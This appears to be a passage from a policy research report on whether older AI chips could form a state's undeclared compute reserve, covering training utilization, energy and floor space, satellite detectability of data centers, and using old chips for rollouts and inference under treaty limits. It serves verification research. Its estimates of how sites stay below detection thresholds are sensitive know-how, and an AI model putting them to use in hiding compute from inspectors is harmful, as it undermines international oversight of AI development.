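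An and colleagues published the time per training step for two models. The utilization figures below are based on the rule of six operations per parameter per token. For the MoE model, only the roughly 2.8 billion parameters used for each token are counted.

| Model | Chips | Seconds per step | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B (dense) | 64 | 64.1 | 51% |
| LLaMA 13B (dense) | 512 | 9.7 | 42% |
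| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 40 | 79.6 | 32% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 320 | 10.7 | 30% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 640 | 6.5 | 24% |

(An and colleagues give a scaling efficiency of 91 percent for the dense model, but their step times work out at 82 percent.)

The MoE results probably overstate how well the cluster handles MoE training. High-Flyer divided the model into ten pipeline stages, which left only about 26 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer data on each chip, so the model's experts did not need to be spread across servers. A much larger model would need its experts spread out this way. With eight chips sharing one network card, the expert traffic in the earlier example would take about 260 milliseconds, eight times as long as the arithmetic. High-Flyer's next server design gives every chip its own network card, a change An and colleagues attribute to MoE training.

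Limited memory can slow or prevent training even without much network traffic. Yuan and colleagues trained a 10-billion-parameter MoE model on eight 40 GB A100s and reached 47 TFLOP/s per chip, or 15 percent of peak. The other training systems they tried ran out of memory.

The evidence for V100s is thinner. GPT-3, a dense model, ran at about 20 percent of peak on them. Fernandez and colleagues found lower utilization on V100s than on A100s, partly because V100s lack the fastest attention routines, but gave no percentage.

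*HeterMoE* (2025) allows a more direct comparison on an MoE model. Two A100s were on average 1.14 times as fast as a mixed group of two V100s and two of the cheaper A40s, and the mixed group was 1.66 times as fast as four V100s. One A100 therefore did the work of about 3.8 V100s, although its peak speed is only 2.5 times as high. The V100s ran the model's expert layers about as well as the A40s but were slower at attention, especially on long texts. Four V100s reached 84 percent of the mixed group's speed with 4,000-token sequences and 52 percent with 32,000-token sequences.

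Link speed is unlikely to put a hard limit on V100 training. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's theoretical model, V100 clusters scale almost linearly up to about 2e27 FLOP when training sparse networks such as mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. All the V100s still working could not do that much arithmetic in three months, even at peak speed. The theoretical model is optimistic, though, and assumes that the router divides tokens evenly among the experts.

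### The same models on newer chips

No public benchmark appears to run a large current MoE model on both A100s and Blackwell chips. The nearest substitute is NVIDIA's comparison of H100s and Blackwell chips in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*:

| Model and format | H100 (TFLOP/s) | GB200 (TFLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, BF16 | 320 | 750 | 2.3 |
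| DeepSeek-V3, FP8 | 368 | 1,048 | 2.8 |

The GB200's peak speed is about 2.5 times the H100's in both formats. In BF16, the two chips ran at 32 and 30 percent of peak, so well-tuned software made up for the slower links between H100 servers. DeepSeek-V3 was harder, and NVIDIA had to overlap the expert traffic with other work. This took extra memory, which was available only because FP8 had shrunk the activations. On A100s, engineers would probably have to recalculate more results instead.

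These conditions are favorable because NVIDIA's own engineers did the tuning and forced the router to spread tokens evenly. Other developers may do much worse on new hardware. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 percent of BF16 peak for steady pretraining on B300s, or 18 percent including slow periods after restarts.

### Training across several sites

A state with several medium-sized clusters could try to combine them to train one model. In ordinary data parallelism, the sites would have to exchange gradients after every batch, usually every few seconds. DiLoCo, a method for training over slow connections, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then average their changes to the model and continue from the result.

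*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) tested DiLoCo on models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. DiLoCo reduced communication more than a hundredfold and reached a lower loss than ordinary data parallelism. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that earlier work matched ordinary training with up to eight copies of the model and tolerated delays of several seconds. It adds that researchers have mostly compared losses and done little to check how well the models perform after fine-tuning.

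The models in these tests are far smaller than one with 1.6 trillion parameters. DiLoCo also doesn't overcome the chips' small memory, because each site still needs enough chips, joined by fast links, to hold a complete copy of the model. For the 1.6-trillion-parameter model, that means at least 320 of the larger-memory A100s or 800 V100s per site, before counting activations. DiLoCo might therefore connect a few clusters of several thousand A100s each, but it could not combine servers scattered among hundreds of offices to train a model of that size.

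### A utilization range for old chips

For a large MoE model, the 40 percent assumed in the first calculations is too high. High-Flyer's 24 to 32 percent is the best direct evidence for A100s. Failures and restarts would lower those figures, as would a model large enough to need expert traffic between servers. A standard A100 server has a much better network than High-Flyer's, which would partly offset these losses. A reasonable central estimate is 25 percent. The low end is the 15 percent that Yuan and colleagues measured on 40 GB chips. The high end is slightly above the H100's 32 percent in BF16, because the A100 has faster links relative to its computing speed.

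The HeterMoE comparison implies that a V100 reaches about two-thirds of the A100's utilization. Its smaller memory and slower network justify a slightly lower estimate.

| | Low | Central | High | FLOP per chip in 100 days, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 15% | 25% | 35% | 6.7e20 |
| V100 | 8% | 15% | 20% | 1.6e20 |

The ranges assume well-connected clusters of at most a few thousand chips. There is little public evidence on much larger clusters, and the only sign that utilization could be sustained at that scale is the leaked figure of 32 to 36 percent for GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s.

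A state could avoid the expert traffic of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model by training a dense model, probably at 40 to 50 percent utilization on A100s. That would double utilization, but the dense model would still cost far more to train. NVIDIA cites MoE models that cost about a tenth as much to train as dense models of the same quality.

The A100's disadvantage also depends on who runs the newer chips. An A100 at 25 percent utilization delivers 78 TFLOP/s. A GB200 chip running at NVIDIA's speed for DeepSeek-V3 matches 13 such A100s, while a B300 running at the average speed in *Beam Model Technical Report* matches only five.

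## Engineering estimates of electricity, floor space and visibility

The 13 A100s that match one GB200 chip on DeepSeek-V3 have a combined rated power of 5,200 watts, compared with 1,200 for the GB200. Old chips therefore need more electricity, racks, floor space and cooling for the same training run. This affects the running cost of a covert reserve and how easily outsiders could see it.

### Energy per unit of training

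A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a chip's peak speed by its rated power gives its operations per joule. The last two columns are based on the smallest number format commonly used for training on each chip.

| Chip | Trillion operations per joule, 16-bit | Energy per operation (H100 = 1) | Trillion operations per joule, best format | Energy per operation (H100 in FP8 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
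| V100 | 0.42 | 3.4 | 0.42 (FP16) | 6.8 |
| A100 | 0.78 | 1.8 | 0.78 (BF16) | 3.6 |
| H100 | 1.41 | 1 | 2.83 (FP8) | 1 |
| B200 (in GB200) | 2.08 | 0.7 | 4.17 (FP8) | 0.7 |

If the B200 trained entirely in 4 bits, its energy per operation would halve again, and an A100 would need almost 11 times as much. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency has historically doubled every two years. From the V100 to the B200, efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic rose only fivefold in seven years, or 26 percent a year. NVIDIA's chips match the 40 percent trend only if the gain from switching to FP8 is included.

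Measurements and estimates for GPT-3 give similar ratios. The table covers a training run of 300 billion tokens and includes the whole site's electricity.

| Chips | Energy (MWh) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| V100, FP16 | 1,287 | OpenAI's power measurements |
| A100, BF16 | about 670 | 34 days on 1,024 chips, at 800 watts each |
| H100, BF16 | about 300 | benchmark speeds and estimated site power |
| H100, FP8 | about 205 | same |
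| GB200, FP8 | about 160 | scaled from the H100 |

The V100 figure comes from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. *Energy Concerns with HPC Systems and Applications* (2023) cites a lower estimate of 936 MWh and also gives the 34 days for the A100s. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, estimated that 128 H100s used 3.63 joules per token in BF16 and 2.46 in FP8. The GB200 figure is the roughest because it relies on NVIDIA's benchmark results for a larger model, which imply that a GB200 chip is about 2.2 times as fast as an H100, and on the chip's rated power, which is 1.7 times as high.

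On these figures, the V100s used about four times as much energy as H100s would in the same format, and about six times as much as H100s would in FP8. Switching to FP8 would therefore cut the H100s' energy use by about a third, less than the half expected from the datasheets.

The A100's energy disadvantage is much smaller for some models. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues, 2025) reports the electricity used to train a weather-forecasting model on A100s and on H100s in the same supercomputer. The A100s used 120.7 kWh and the H100s 115.6 kWh, counting the servers' processors and memory as well as the GPUs. The A100s therefore used about 4 percent more electricity, whereas the datasheets imply 81 percent more. This suggests that the model made little use of the H100's faster tensor cores. Large language models depend on those cores, so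 the datasheet ratio is a better guide for them.

### Matching 100,000 H100s

Suppose a state wanted the 16-bit computing power of 100,000 H100s. It would need about 317,000 A100s or 790,000 V100s, if all three chips reached the same utilization. Turning those numbers into a building takes several assumptions:

- The site draws twice its chips' rated power, which is Epoch AI's rule of thumb.
- An eight-chip server needs 3.5 kW with V100s, 6.5 kW with A100s and 10.2 kW with H100s.
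- The older servers go into ordinary air-cooled racks that can each supply 15 kW, which is enough for four V100 servers or two A100 servers. The H100 servers go four to a rack in a hall built for them.
- Each rack takes up 2.5 square meters, including its share of the aisles.
- Electricity costs $0.08 per kWh.

The rack layouts, floor space and electricity price are round figures for illustration.

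| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 (in GB200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 790,000 | 317,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Rated power of the chips (MW) | 237 | 127 | 70 | 47 |
| Power of the whole site (MW) | 475 | 254 | 140 | 95 |
| Racks | 24,700 | 19,800 | 3,100 | 550 |
| Server hall (square meters) | 62,000 | 50,000 | 8,000 | 1,400 |
| Electricity for 100 days (GWh) | 1,140 | 610 | 336 | 228 |
| Electricity bill for 100 days | $91 million | $49 million | $27 million | $18 million |

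The V100 column is hypothetical because probably only about 300,000 V100s still work worldwide. The reserve in the A100 column would require nearly all of China's working A100s and A800s, or about 30 percent of those in the United States.

If the H100s trained in FP8 and gained as much speed as in Patel and Nishball's benchmark, matching them would take about 470,000 A100s and 375 MW. The published training runs that used FP8 gained less, so both figures are near the upper end.

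Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, close to the 140 MW here. The rule of thumb also fits measured power. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* that H100 servers averaged at most 76 percent of their rated 10.2 kW during training, or about 970 watts per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center database adds 14 percent for other computing equipment and another 20 to 40 percent for cooling and electrical losses. Applying these additions to the measured power gives 1.9 to 2.2 times the chip's rated 700 watts. A grid connection would have to cover the servers' full rating, which raises the total to 2.5 to 2.9 times the chip's rating.

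A100s also draw less power than they are rated for. *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (2022) reports that 256 A100s used 13.8 MWh in eight days of language-model training, an average of about 280 watts each. The A100 electricity bill could therefore be closer to $35 million than $49 million, though at $0.15 per kWh it would be $65 million even with the lower power use.

Almost all of the electricity becomes heat. Epoch AI describes a Google building in Nebraska whose seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, can remove about 210 MW of heat. The A100 site would need about seven to nine such towers, and the H100 site four or five.

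### What would limit an old fleet

Electricity costs would not stop a government from using older chips it already owned. Patel and Nishball estimate that an eight-chip H100 server costs about $250,000, including its share of networking and storage, so 100,000 new H100s would cost $3.1 billion. Using A100s instead would add only about $22 million in electricity costs per 100 days.

A new building would cost much more than the power. In Epoch AI's model, the building, land and utility connections cost $12 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. That comes to about $2.2 billion for the A100 site and $1.2 billion for the H100 site.

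The grid connection would probably cause the longest delay. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation. In July 2024, the Memphis utility was planning a 150 MW substation for xAI's Colossus site. By May 2025 xAI was receiving 150 MW, and the utility expected to supply another 150 MW that fall. While waiting for grid power, xAI installed gas turbines, and aerial photographs from April 2025 show 35 of them.

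An owner could avoid waiting for power at one large site by leaving the chips where they are, but would have to accept slow connections among many smaller sites. Air-cooled V100 and A100 servers fit in ordinary data centers, which already have the power and cooling to support them, while a GB200 rack needs liquid cooling and far more power than a normal rack can supply.

Failures would be a serious problem at the large site. At BLOOM's rate of about one failure per five chip-years, 317,000 A100s would have about 174 failures a day, or one every eight minutes. An ordinary synchronous run would make no progress unless it recovered in less than eight minutes. At the rate Meta recorded for Llama 3, 100,000 H100s doing the same work would have a failure about every half hour. Software that isolates the faulty group of chips and lets the rest continue would help both clusters, but there is no public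 record of it working on anything close to 317,000 chips.

It is harder to judge whether China would have enough spare chips. It has perhaps 330,000 working A100s and A800s, of which only about 13,000 would be left over as spares. In 100 days, the A100 fleet would lose about 300 chips at the replacement rate on Delta, but between 11,000 and 22,000 at the rate on Jean Zay during BLOOM's training. Fans, power supplies and circuit boards for servers that are no longer in production could run out sooner, but there are no public data on how many are in stock.

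Staffing looks manageable by comparison. If one failure in ten needed a technician for two hours, repairs would take about 35 technician-hours a day. But engineers who can keep a cluster of this size training are much scarcer than technicians who can replace a server.

### Whether satellites would see it

According to Epoch AI, satellite analysts recognize an AI data center mainly by the cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. All three grow with the site's power, whatever chips are inside.

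Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above about 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to find. Their main evidence is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published in 2025. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

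Four sites are too few to establish a boundary. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real boundary could be anywhere in that range. A classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure relies on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

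Cooling equipment probably makes data centers easier to recognize once they reach about 10 MW. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10 MW site needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. A row of towers beside such a small building is unusual, since 3 percent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. At 1 MW, the cooling units look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

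The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful about searching by satellite, warning that even very large data centers may look too generic to find unless their location is already known. It calls automated detection mostly conceptual. Clymer's result does not settle the disagreement, because recognizing known data centers is easier than searching a whole country, where even a low rate of false alarms could produce thousands of suspect buildings. Epoch AI also describes Amazon's standard data centers as an exception above 10 MW, because they can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

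Analysts who know where to look can learn a good deal about sites not far above the boundary. Epoch AI's analysts counted 17 cooling units on the roof of an unfinished building at a site with 16 MW of computing equipment, described on the *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* page.

Satellite images are most useful during construction, so they help less with old chips. For example, an April 2025 image of the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates shows unfinished foundations, although the developer announced that month that the steel structures were complete. The buildings that received A100s from 2020 to 2022 were finished long ago. An image can confirm that such a building is a data center but cannot show which chips are inside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, most of which presumably do ordinary computing.

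Public searches have also concentrated on newer sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent (range 30 to 79 percent) of the world's working AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026. With some exceptions, the database includes only data centers that opened in 2024 or later, when NVIDIA had already sold nearly all of its A100s.

Thermal imaging may eventually help. SatVu (2025), a British satellite company, released a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining site in Texas, one of the largest data centers in the United States, that shows details down to 3.5 meters. The company chose the example, and such a large site is a poor test of whether the method works at 5 MW. Federation of American Scientists researchers list thermal imaging as a subject for future work.

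### What 10 MW of old chips can do

At 254 MW, the A100 site in the earlier example would be easier to see than the 140 MW H100 site, but both are more than ten times the 10 MW boundary. The extra power matters more for smaller sites. The next table shows how many chips a 10 MW site could run, using the same rule of thumb. The FLOP column assumes a large mixture-of-experts model. It uses the central utilization estimates of 15 percent for V100s and 25 percent for A100s, and NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 speeds for the newer chips.

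| Chip | Chips in 10 MW | H100e at 16 bits | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16,700 | 2,100 | 2.7e24 |
| A100 | 12,500 | 3,900 | 8.4e24 |
| H100 | 7,100 | 7,100 | 2.3e25 |
| B200 (in GB200) | 4,200 | 10,500 | 3.8e25 |

If the 10 MW covers only the computing equipment, every figure rises by 20 to 40 percent.

Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), but that conversion does not work for older chips. A100s providing 10,000 H100e would draw about 25 MW. Using old chips therefore makes a site of a given computing power more visible. A 5,000 H100e cluster would draw about 7 MW if built with H100s and almost 13 MW if built with A100s, so only the A100 cluster would exceed the 10 MW boundary.

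A site just below the boundary could still train a substantial model. In 100 days, 12,500 A100s could do more than twice the computing used to train Falcon 180B, or about 40 percent of the leaked figure for GPT-4. Training a dense model at 40 percent utilization would raise the total to about 1.3e25 FLOP.

Few known A100 clusters reach 10 MW. By the same rule, Meta's Research SuperCluster would draw about 13 MW, Leonardo about 11 MW, High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s about 8 MW, and Perlmutter about 6 MW. These estimates cover only the A100s, and a building that also holds other equipment would draw more.

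Deliberate concealment would make data centers even harder to detect by satellite, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says satellite and infrared images would probably help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings, partly because advances in distributed training may let many data centers work as one.

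## System experiments with older chips in inference, reinforcement learning and data processing

Pretraining needs thousands of chips working in sync, which old chips do poorly. Developers also use a great deal of computing to run existing models and models still in training. They do this to answer users, generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, write and sort training data, and test new versions. These jobs divide into millions of separate tasks, so the chips can be in different buildings with ordinary connections between them.

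| Work | What the chips produce | Mostly reading or writing | How long the result can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving a model | Answers for users | Both | Seconds |
| Rollouts | Answers or actions for a program to score | Writing | A few training steps |
| Synthetic data | Text for later training | Writing | Weeks |
| Filtering data | A score or label for each document | Reading | Weeks |
| Evaluation | Test answers from a new model | Both | Hours or days |

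The waiting times are rough, and some paying customers also accept answers overnight.

### Why writing suits old chips better than reading

A language model first reads the prompt, processing all its tokens at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must fetch the model's active weights from memory, along with stored results for earlier tokens (the key-value cache, or KV cache). The chip can use one fetch of the weights for many answers at once, but its arithmetic units are still idle most of the time. Writing speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and the A100 is less far behind the H100 in bandwidth than in arithmetic speed.

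*RollArt* (2025) compares H800s, which have fast arithmetic, with H20s, which have slow arithmetic but fast memory. On hardware of equal cost, the H800s took 53 percent as long as the H20s when the task mostly involved processing input. When it mostly involved generating output, the H20s took 49 to 79 percent as long as the H800s. Old chips should likewise do better at rollouts and synthetic data, which mostly involve generating output, than at filtering, which mostly involves processing input, although filtering often needs only small models.

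Hardware failures also do less damage during rollout generation than during pretraining. *RLBoost* (2025) notes that machines generating rollouts operate independently, so a developer can mix chip types or use cloud machines that the provider can reclaim at any time. If an A100 server fails, the developer loses only the rollouts in progress on that server.

### How much compute goes to this work

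AI companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference for its products and research and development, after giving research and development a larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

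AI developers spend only a small part of their research compute budget on the training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, when it spent about $5 billion on research compute. The share was 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. If OpenAI's share was still about 10 percent in 2025, its final training runs used about 5 percent of all its compute.

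Old chips could not simply take over the other 95 percent, because it includes experiments and unreleased models, which involve training of their own, as well as serving users and producing synthetic data. Rollouts for a released model are in the 5 percent, because Denain and Wu count reinforcement learning as part of the final run. Their figures are shares of spending. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably account for more than 5 percent of the arithmetic. Dean separates the uses more finely, forecasting that in 2027 a leading company will use 20 percent of its compute for synthetic data and 35 percent for experiments.

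The demand is large compared with the old fleet. Half of the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 is about 870,000 H100e, which is more than the combined 600,000 H100e of all the V100s and A100s that probably still work.

The clearest published figure for reinforcement learning comes from a smaller developer, Prime Intellect. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that rollouts took 4.5 times as much compute as training for a 32-billion-parameter model. This ratio is hard to explain by counting operations alone. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so a ratio of 4.5 would mean generating more than 13 tokens for every token used in training. The team discarded problems on which all the answers earned the same reward, but probably not enough of them to explain the ratio. The ratio more likely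 compares the capacity of the chips assigned to each task.

Chips that generate rollouts use little of their computing capacity. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining but 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, and their appendix uses a lower range of 1 to 10 percent.

### Reinforcement learning on mixed hardware

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) divides a step of reinforcement learning into four timed phases: generating rollouts, scoring them, updating the model, and sending the new weights back to the machines that generate rollouts. If the phases run one after another, many chips sit idle. Newer systems overlap the phases on separate groups of chips. The rollouts then come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained, a delay known as policy lag.

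INTELLECT-2 used unusually scattered machines. Jaghouar and colleagues trained the model in a cluster they controlled, while outside contributors around the world generated its answers (rollouts) on whatever GPUs they had. Each training step used 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 math and coding problems. Sending 62 GB of new weights to all the machines took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits a second. In the run with shorter answers, a full batch was ready about 22 minutes after the weights arrived. Each step also took the training cluster about 22 minutes, so it was rarely idle. The model's rewards rose significantly over the run.

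*HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a cluster of 24 A100s and 40 cards with slower memory (24 L40Ss and 16 L4s). All 64 chips together had 1.57 to 2.0 times the throughput of the A100s alone. The extra cards increased total 16-bit speed 2.4-fold and total memory bandwidth about 1.5-fold, so the throughput gain was between the two. When the researchers simulated the delays between distant regions, the gain fell to between 1.09 and 1.77 times. Mixing chips made no noticeable difference to accuracy on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. But the throughput tests limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model.

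Two other systems used H800s for training and H20s for rollouts. *StreamRL* (2025) describes a test with 32 H20s in a separate data center, which gave 23 to 31 percent more throughput for the same hardware cost. In *AReaL-Hex* (2025), a mixed cluster generated rollouts 1.35 to 1.61 times as fast as one with only H800s. China's roughly 1.5 million H20s are therefore worth more for this work than their arithmetic speed suggests.

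No published experiment appears to have used V100s to generate rollouts for a current model. The nearest test is by Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, who used two Chinese chips with similar specifications to the older NVIDIA models:

| | BI-V150 | V100 (32 GB) | A910X | A100 (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
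| 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 96 | 125 | 313 | 312 |
| Memory (GB) | 32 | 32 | 64 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 800 | 900 | 1,935 | 2,039 |
| Hourly cost in the study | $0.22 | not tested | $0.67 | not tested |

All the training ran on H800s, at $2.00 an hour. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a rollout group of 16 BI-V150s and 16 A910Xs produced more tokens per dollar than any group that included H800s. The BI-V150 was faster than the A910X on short texts, but its lead narrowed as the texts got longer. The BI-V150 is an imperfect stand-in for the V100 because it supports BF16 and its manufacturer still maintains its software.

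### Speed and cost on an open-weight model

Some of the best data on A100 inference come from tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It has about 120 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. Its weights are mostly in a 4-bit format and take up about 60 GB, so they fit on one 80 GB A100. vLLM's *GPT OSS*, a guide to running the model with a popular inference program, confirms that it works on A100s by default. The A100 has no 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the software converts the weights to 16 bits as it uses them.

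*NVIDIA A100 80GB PCIe (2x)* (2025), a set of benchmark results, gives a peak speed of 1,674 output tokens a second with 128 simultaneous requests, and about 100 with a single request. The test machine had two GPUs, but the settings suggest that the model ran on only one. Generating output at the peak speed takes about 17 trillion operations a second, or 5 percent of the A100's peak computing rate.

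Ornn combined speeds like these with rental prices to estimate the cost of a million output tokens. The "full use" columns assume the chips are always busy, and the "base case" columns use lower speeds.

| Chip | gpt-oss-120b, full use | gpt-oss-120b, base case | Llama 2 70B, full use | Llama 2 70B, base case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.12 | $0.29 | $0.28 | $0.75 |
| H100 | $0.27 | $0.64 | $0.26 | $0.68 |
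| H200 | $0.35 | $0.98 | $0.32 | $0.81 |
| B200 | $0.15 | $0.47 | $0.16 | $0.39 |

The A100 is the cheapest chip for gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model, but not for Llama 2 70B, a dense model. The comparison with the H100 is weak because the two gpt-oss results come from different test setups and Ornn estimated the A100's Llama figures rather than measuring them.

Each new chip still does far more work than an older one. According to SemiAnalysis, a GB200 in a 72-chip rack processes 42,816 gpt-oss tokens a second when each user receives 113 a second, while an H100 processes 5,280. The GB200 thus processes eight times as many tokens with only 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. The gap widens to ninefold at 159 tokens a second per user, so it is probably smaller for work that doesn't need fast responses. An H100 can process 8,973 tokens a second when each user receives 50, according to SemiAnalysis'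 *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100*. These totals include input tokens, unlike the A100's total of 1,674.

### Where old chips fall short

Many current models are much larger than gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-V3's 685 billion parameters take up 685 GB at 8 bits each, slightly more than the 640 GB in a server with eight 80 GB A100s. DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need at least 20 of these A100s or 50 V100s, before counting the KV cache. Nine chips in a GB200 rack could hold the same weights. Converting the weights to 4 bits would halve these numbers, but the model generating the rollouts would then round differently from the one being trained, which can destabilize reinforcement learning.

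Old chips also fall further behind on long prompts, because prompt processing depends on arithmetic speed and they cannot use the faster 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. This puts them at a disadvantage in agentic rollouts where the model has to read files or program output.

Long answers are slow to generate. With 64 requests running at once, the A100 test produced about 26 tokens a second for each answer. At that rate, a 32,000-token answer would take at least 21 minutes, about as long as a training step in INTELLECT-2. Running a single request made it four times as fast but cut the chip's total output by more than 90 percent. Li and colleagues reduced the delay by moving long unfinished answers to the chips with the fastest memory. Their method cut the 95th-percentile completion time by up to 64 percent compared with other ways of scheduling the same hardware.

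Slow answers and slow delivery of new weights both add to policy lag. In *ECHO-2* (2026), Song, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four A100s, using rollouts from remote machines. Training stayed stable with a lag of up to six steps but diverged when they allowed 11. Jaghouar and colleagues found no harm from a lag of up to four steps in tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. There is little public evidence on how much lag the largest models tolerate.

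Song and colleagues also give a formula for the rollout capacity that keeps the training chips busy:

**rollouts needed per minute = *k* × *R* / (*k* × *T* − *B*)**

Here *k* is the number of training steps between weight updates, *R* the number of rollouts per step, *T* the minutes per step and *B* the minutes it takes to deliver new weights. With INTELLECT-2's figures, sending new weights after every step would require 4,096 / (22 − 14), or 512 rollouts a minute. Sending them every five steps would require 20,480 / (110 − 14), or 213 a minute. Accepting more lag cuts the number of machines needed by more than half. The formula is conservative because it assumes the machines stop generating while new weights are being delivered.

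Delivering weights takes much longer for a larger model. At INTELLECT-2's average speed, delivering DeepSeek-V4's 1.6 TB of weights would take six hours. In *AReaL-Hex*, weight updates took 13.5 percent of training time, even though the models were much smaller and the link, at 1.5 gigabytes a second, was twenty times as fast as INTELLECT-2's. Because most 16-bit weights do not change in a given step, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) was able to cut the data sent by a factor of up to about 100 with no effect on the result. The same saving would reduce the six hours to about four minutes, though it may not carry over fully to a model that size.

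### What 50,000 A100s would free

Suppose a state has 50,000 A100s, about 15 percent of the A100s and A800s that probably still work in China. It also has a cluster of newer chips that generates rollouts and trains a model. If the A100s take over the rollouts, the number of newer chips freed depends on how many A100s can replace one newer chip.

| Newer chip | Basis of comparison | New chips replaced per A100 | Chips freed | Their training compute in 100 days (FLOP) |
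|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Memory bandwidth, 80 GB A100 | 0.61 | 30,000 | 9.7e25 |
| H100 | Memory bandwidth, 40 GB A100 | 0.46 | 23,000 | 7.4e25 |
| H100 | 16-bit speed | 0.32 | 16,000 | 5.0e25 |
| GB200 | Memory bandwidth, 80 GB A100 | 0.25 | 13,000 | 1.2e26 |
| GB200 | SemiAnalysis' eightfold gap with the H100 | 0.08 | 3,800 | 3.4e25 |

The last column uses the training speeds that NVIDIA reported for DeepSeek-V3. If the A100s trained a large mixture-of-experts model at 25 percent utilization, they would deliver 3.4e25 FLOP. Using them for rollouts instead frees H100s that can do 1.5 to 3 times as much training. If it frees GB200s, the advantage ranges from more than threefold to none. For writing-heavy rollouts on a model that fits in the A100s' memory, the bandwidth rows give the better estimate for H100s. For GB200s, the best estimate is probably between the two rows.

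The A100s cannot free more chips than were generating rollouts. The freed chips also speed up reinforcement learning less than their number suggests, because faster training uses up rollouts faster. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s with 4.5 chips on rollouts for each chip on training, about 82,000 generate rollouts and 18,000 train. Adding the A100s is equivalent to adding 30,000 H100s to the whole cluster, which makes the run about 30 percent faster once the developer rebalances the work. The developer gets the full benefit shown in the table only if the freed chips do work that needs no rollouts, such as pretraining.

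### What a rule on training compute would count

Denain and Wu point out that people who discuss compute thresholds often mean only the final training run. A treaty that used this definition would still have to specify whether the run includes rollouts. The A100s' work adds nothing to the compute total if the rule counts only the arithmetic that updates the model, but if the rule includes rollouts, each generated token adds a third as much as a token used in training. Synthetic data would probably fall outside either definition, since a different model may have written it months before the run began.

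The fleet would look small even if all its FLOP were counted. At the peak speed in the gpt-oss test, 50,000 A100s would generate about 7 trillion tokens a day. In three days they could match the 20 trillion tokens used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, though much of the text might be repetitive or wrong. A hundred days of this would take only about 7e24 FLOP, less than a quarter of what the same chips could do in pretraining in that time.

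The benefit of using older chips also depends on what the treaty limits. If it capped the FLOP of each training run, freeing H100s would not allow a larger run, but the developer could use more rollouts and better data within the cap. If it capped the number of chips a developer could use, 50,000 undeclared A100s would add the equivalent of 16,000 to 30,000 H100s for generating rollouts.

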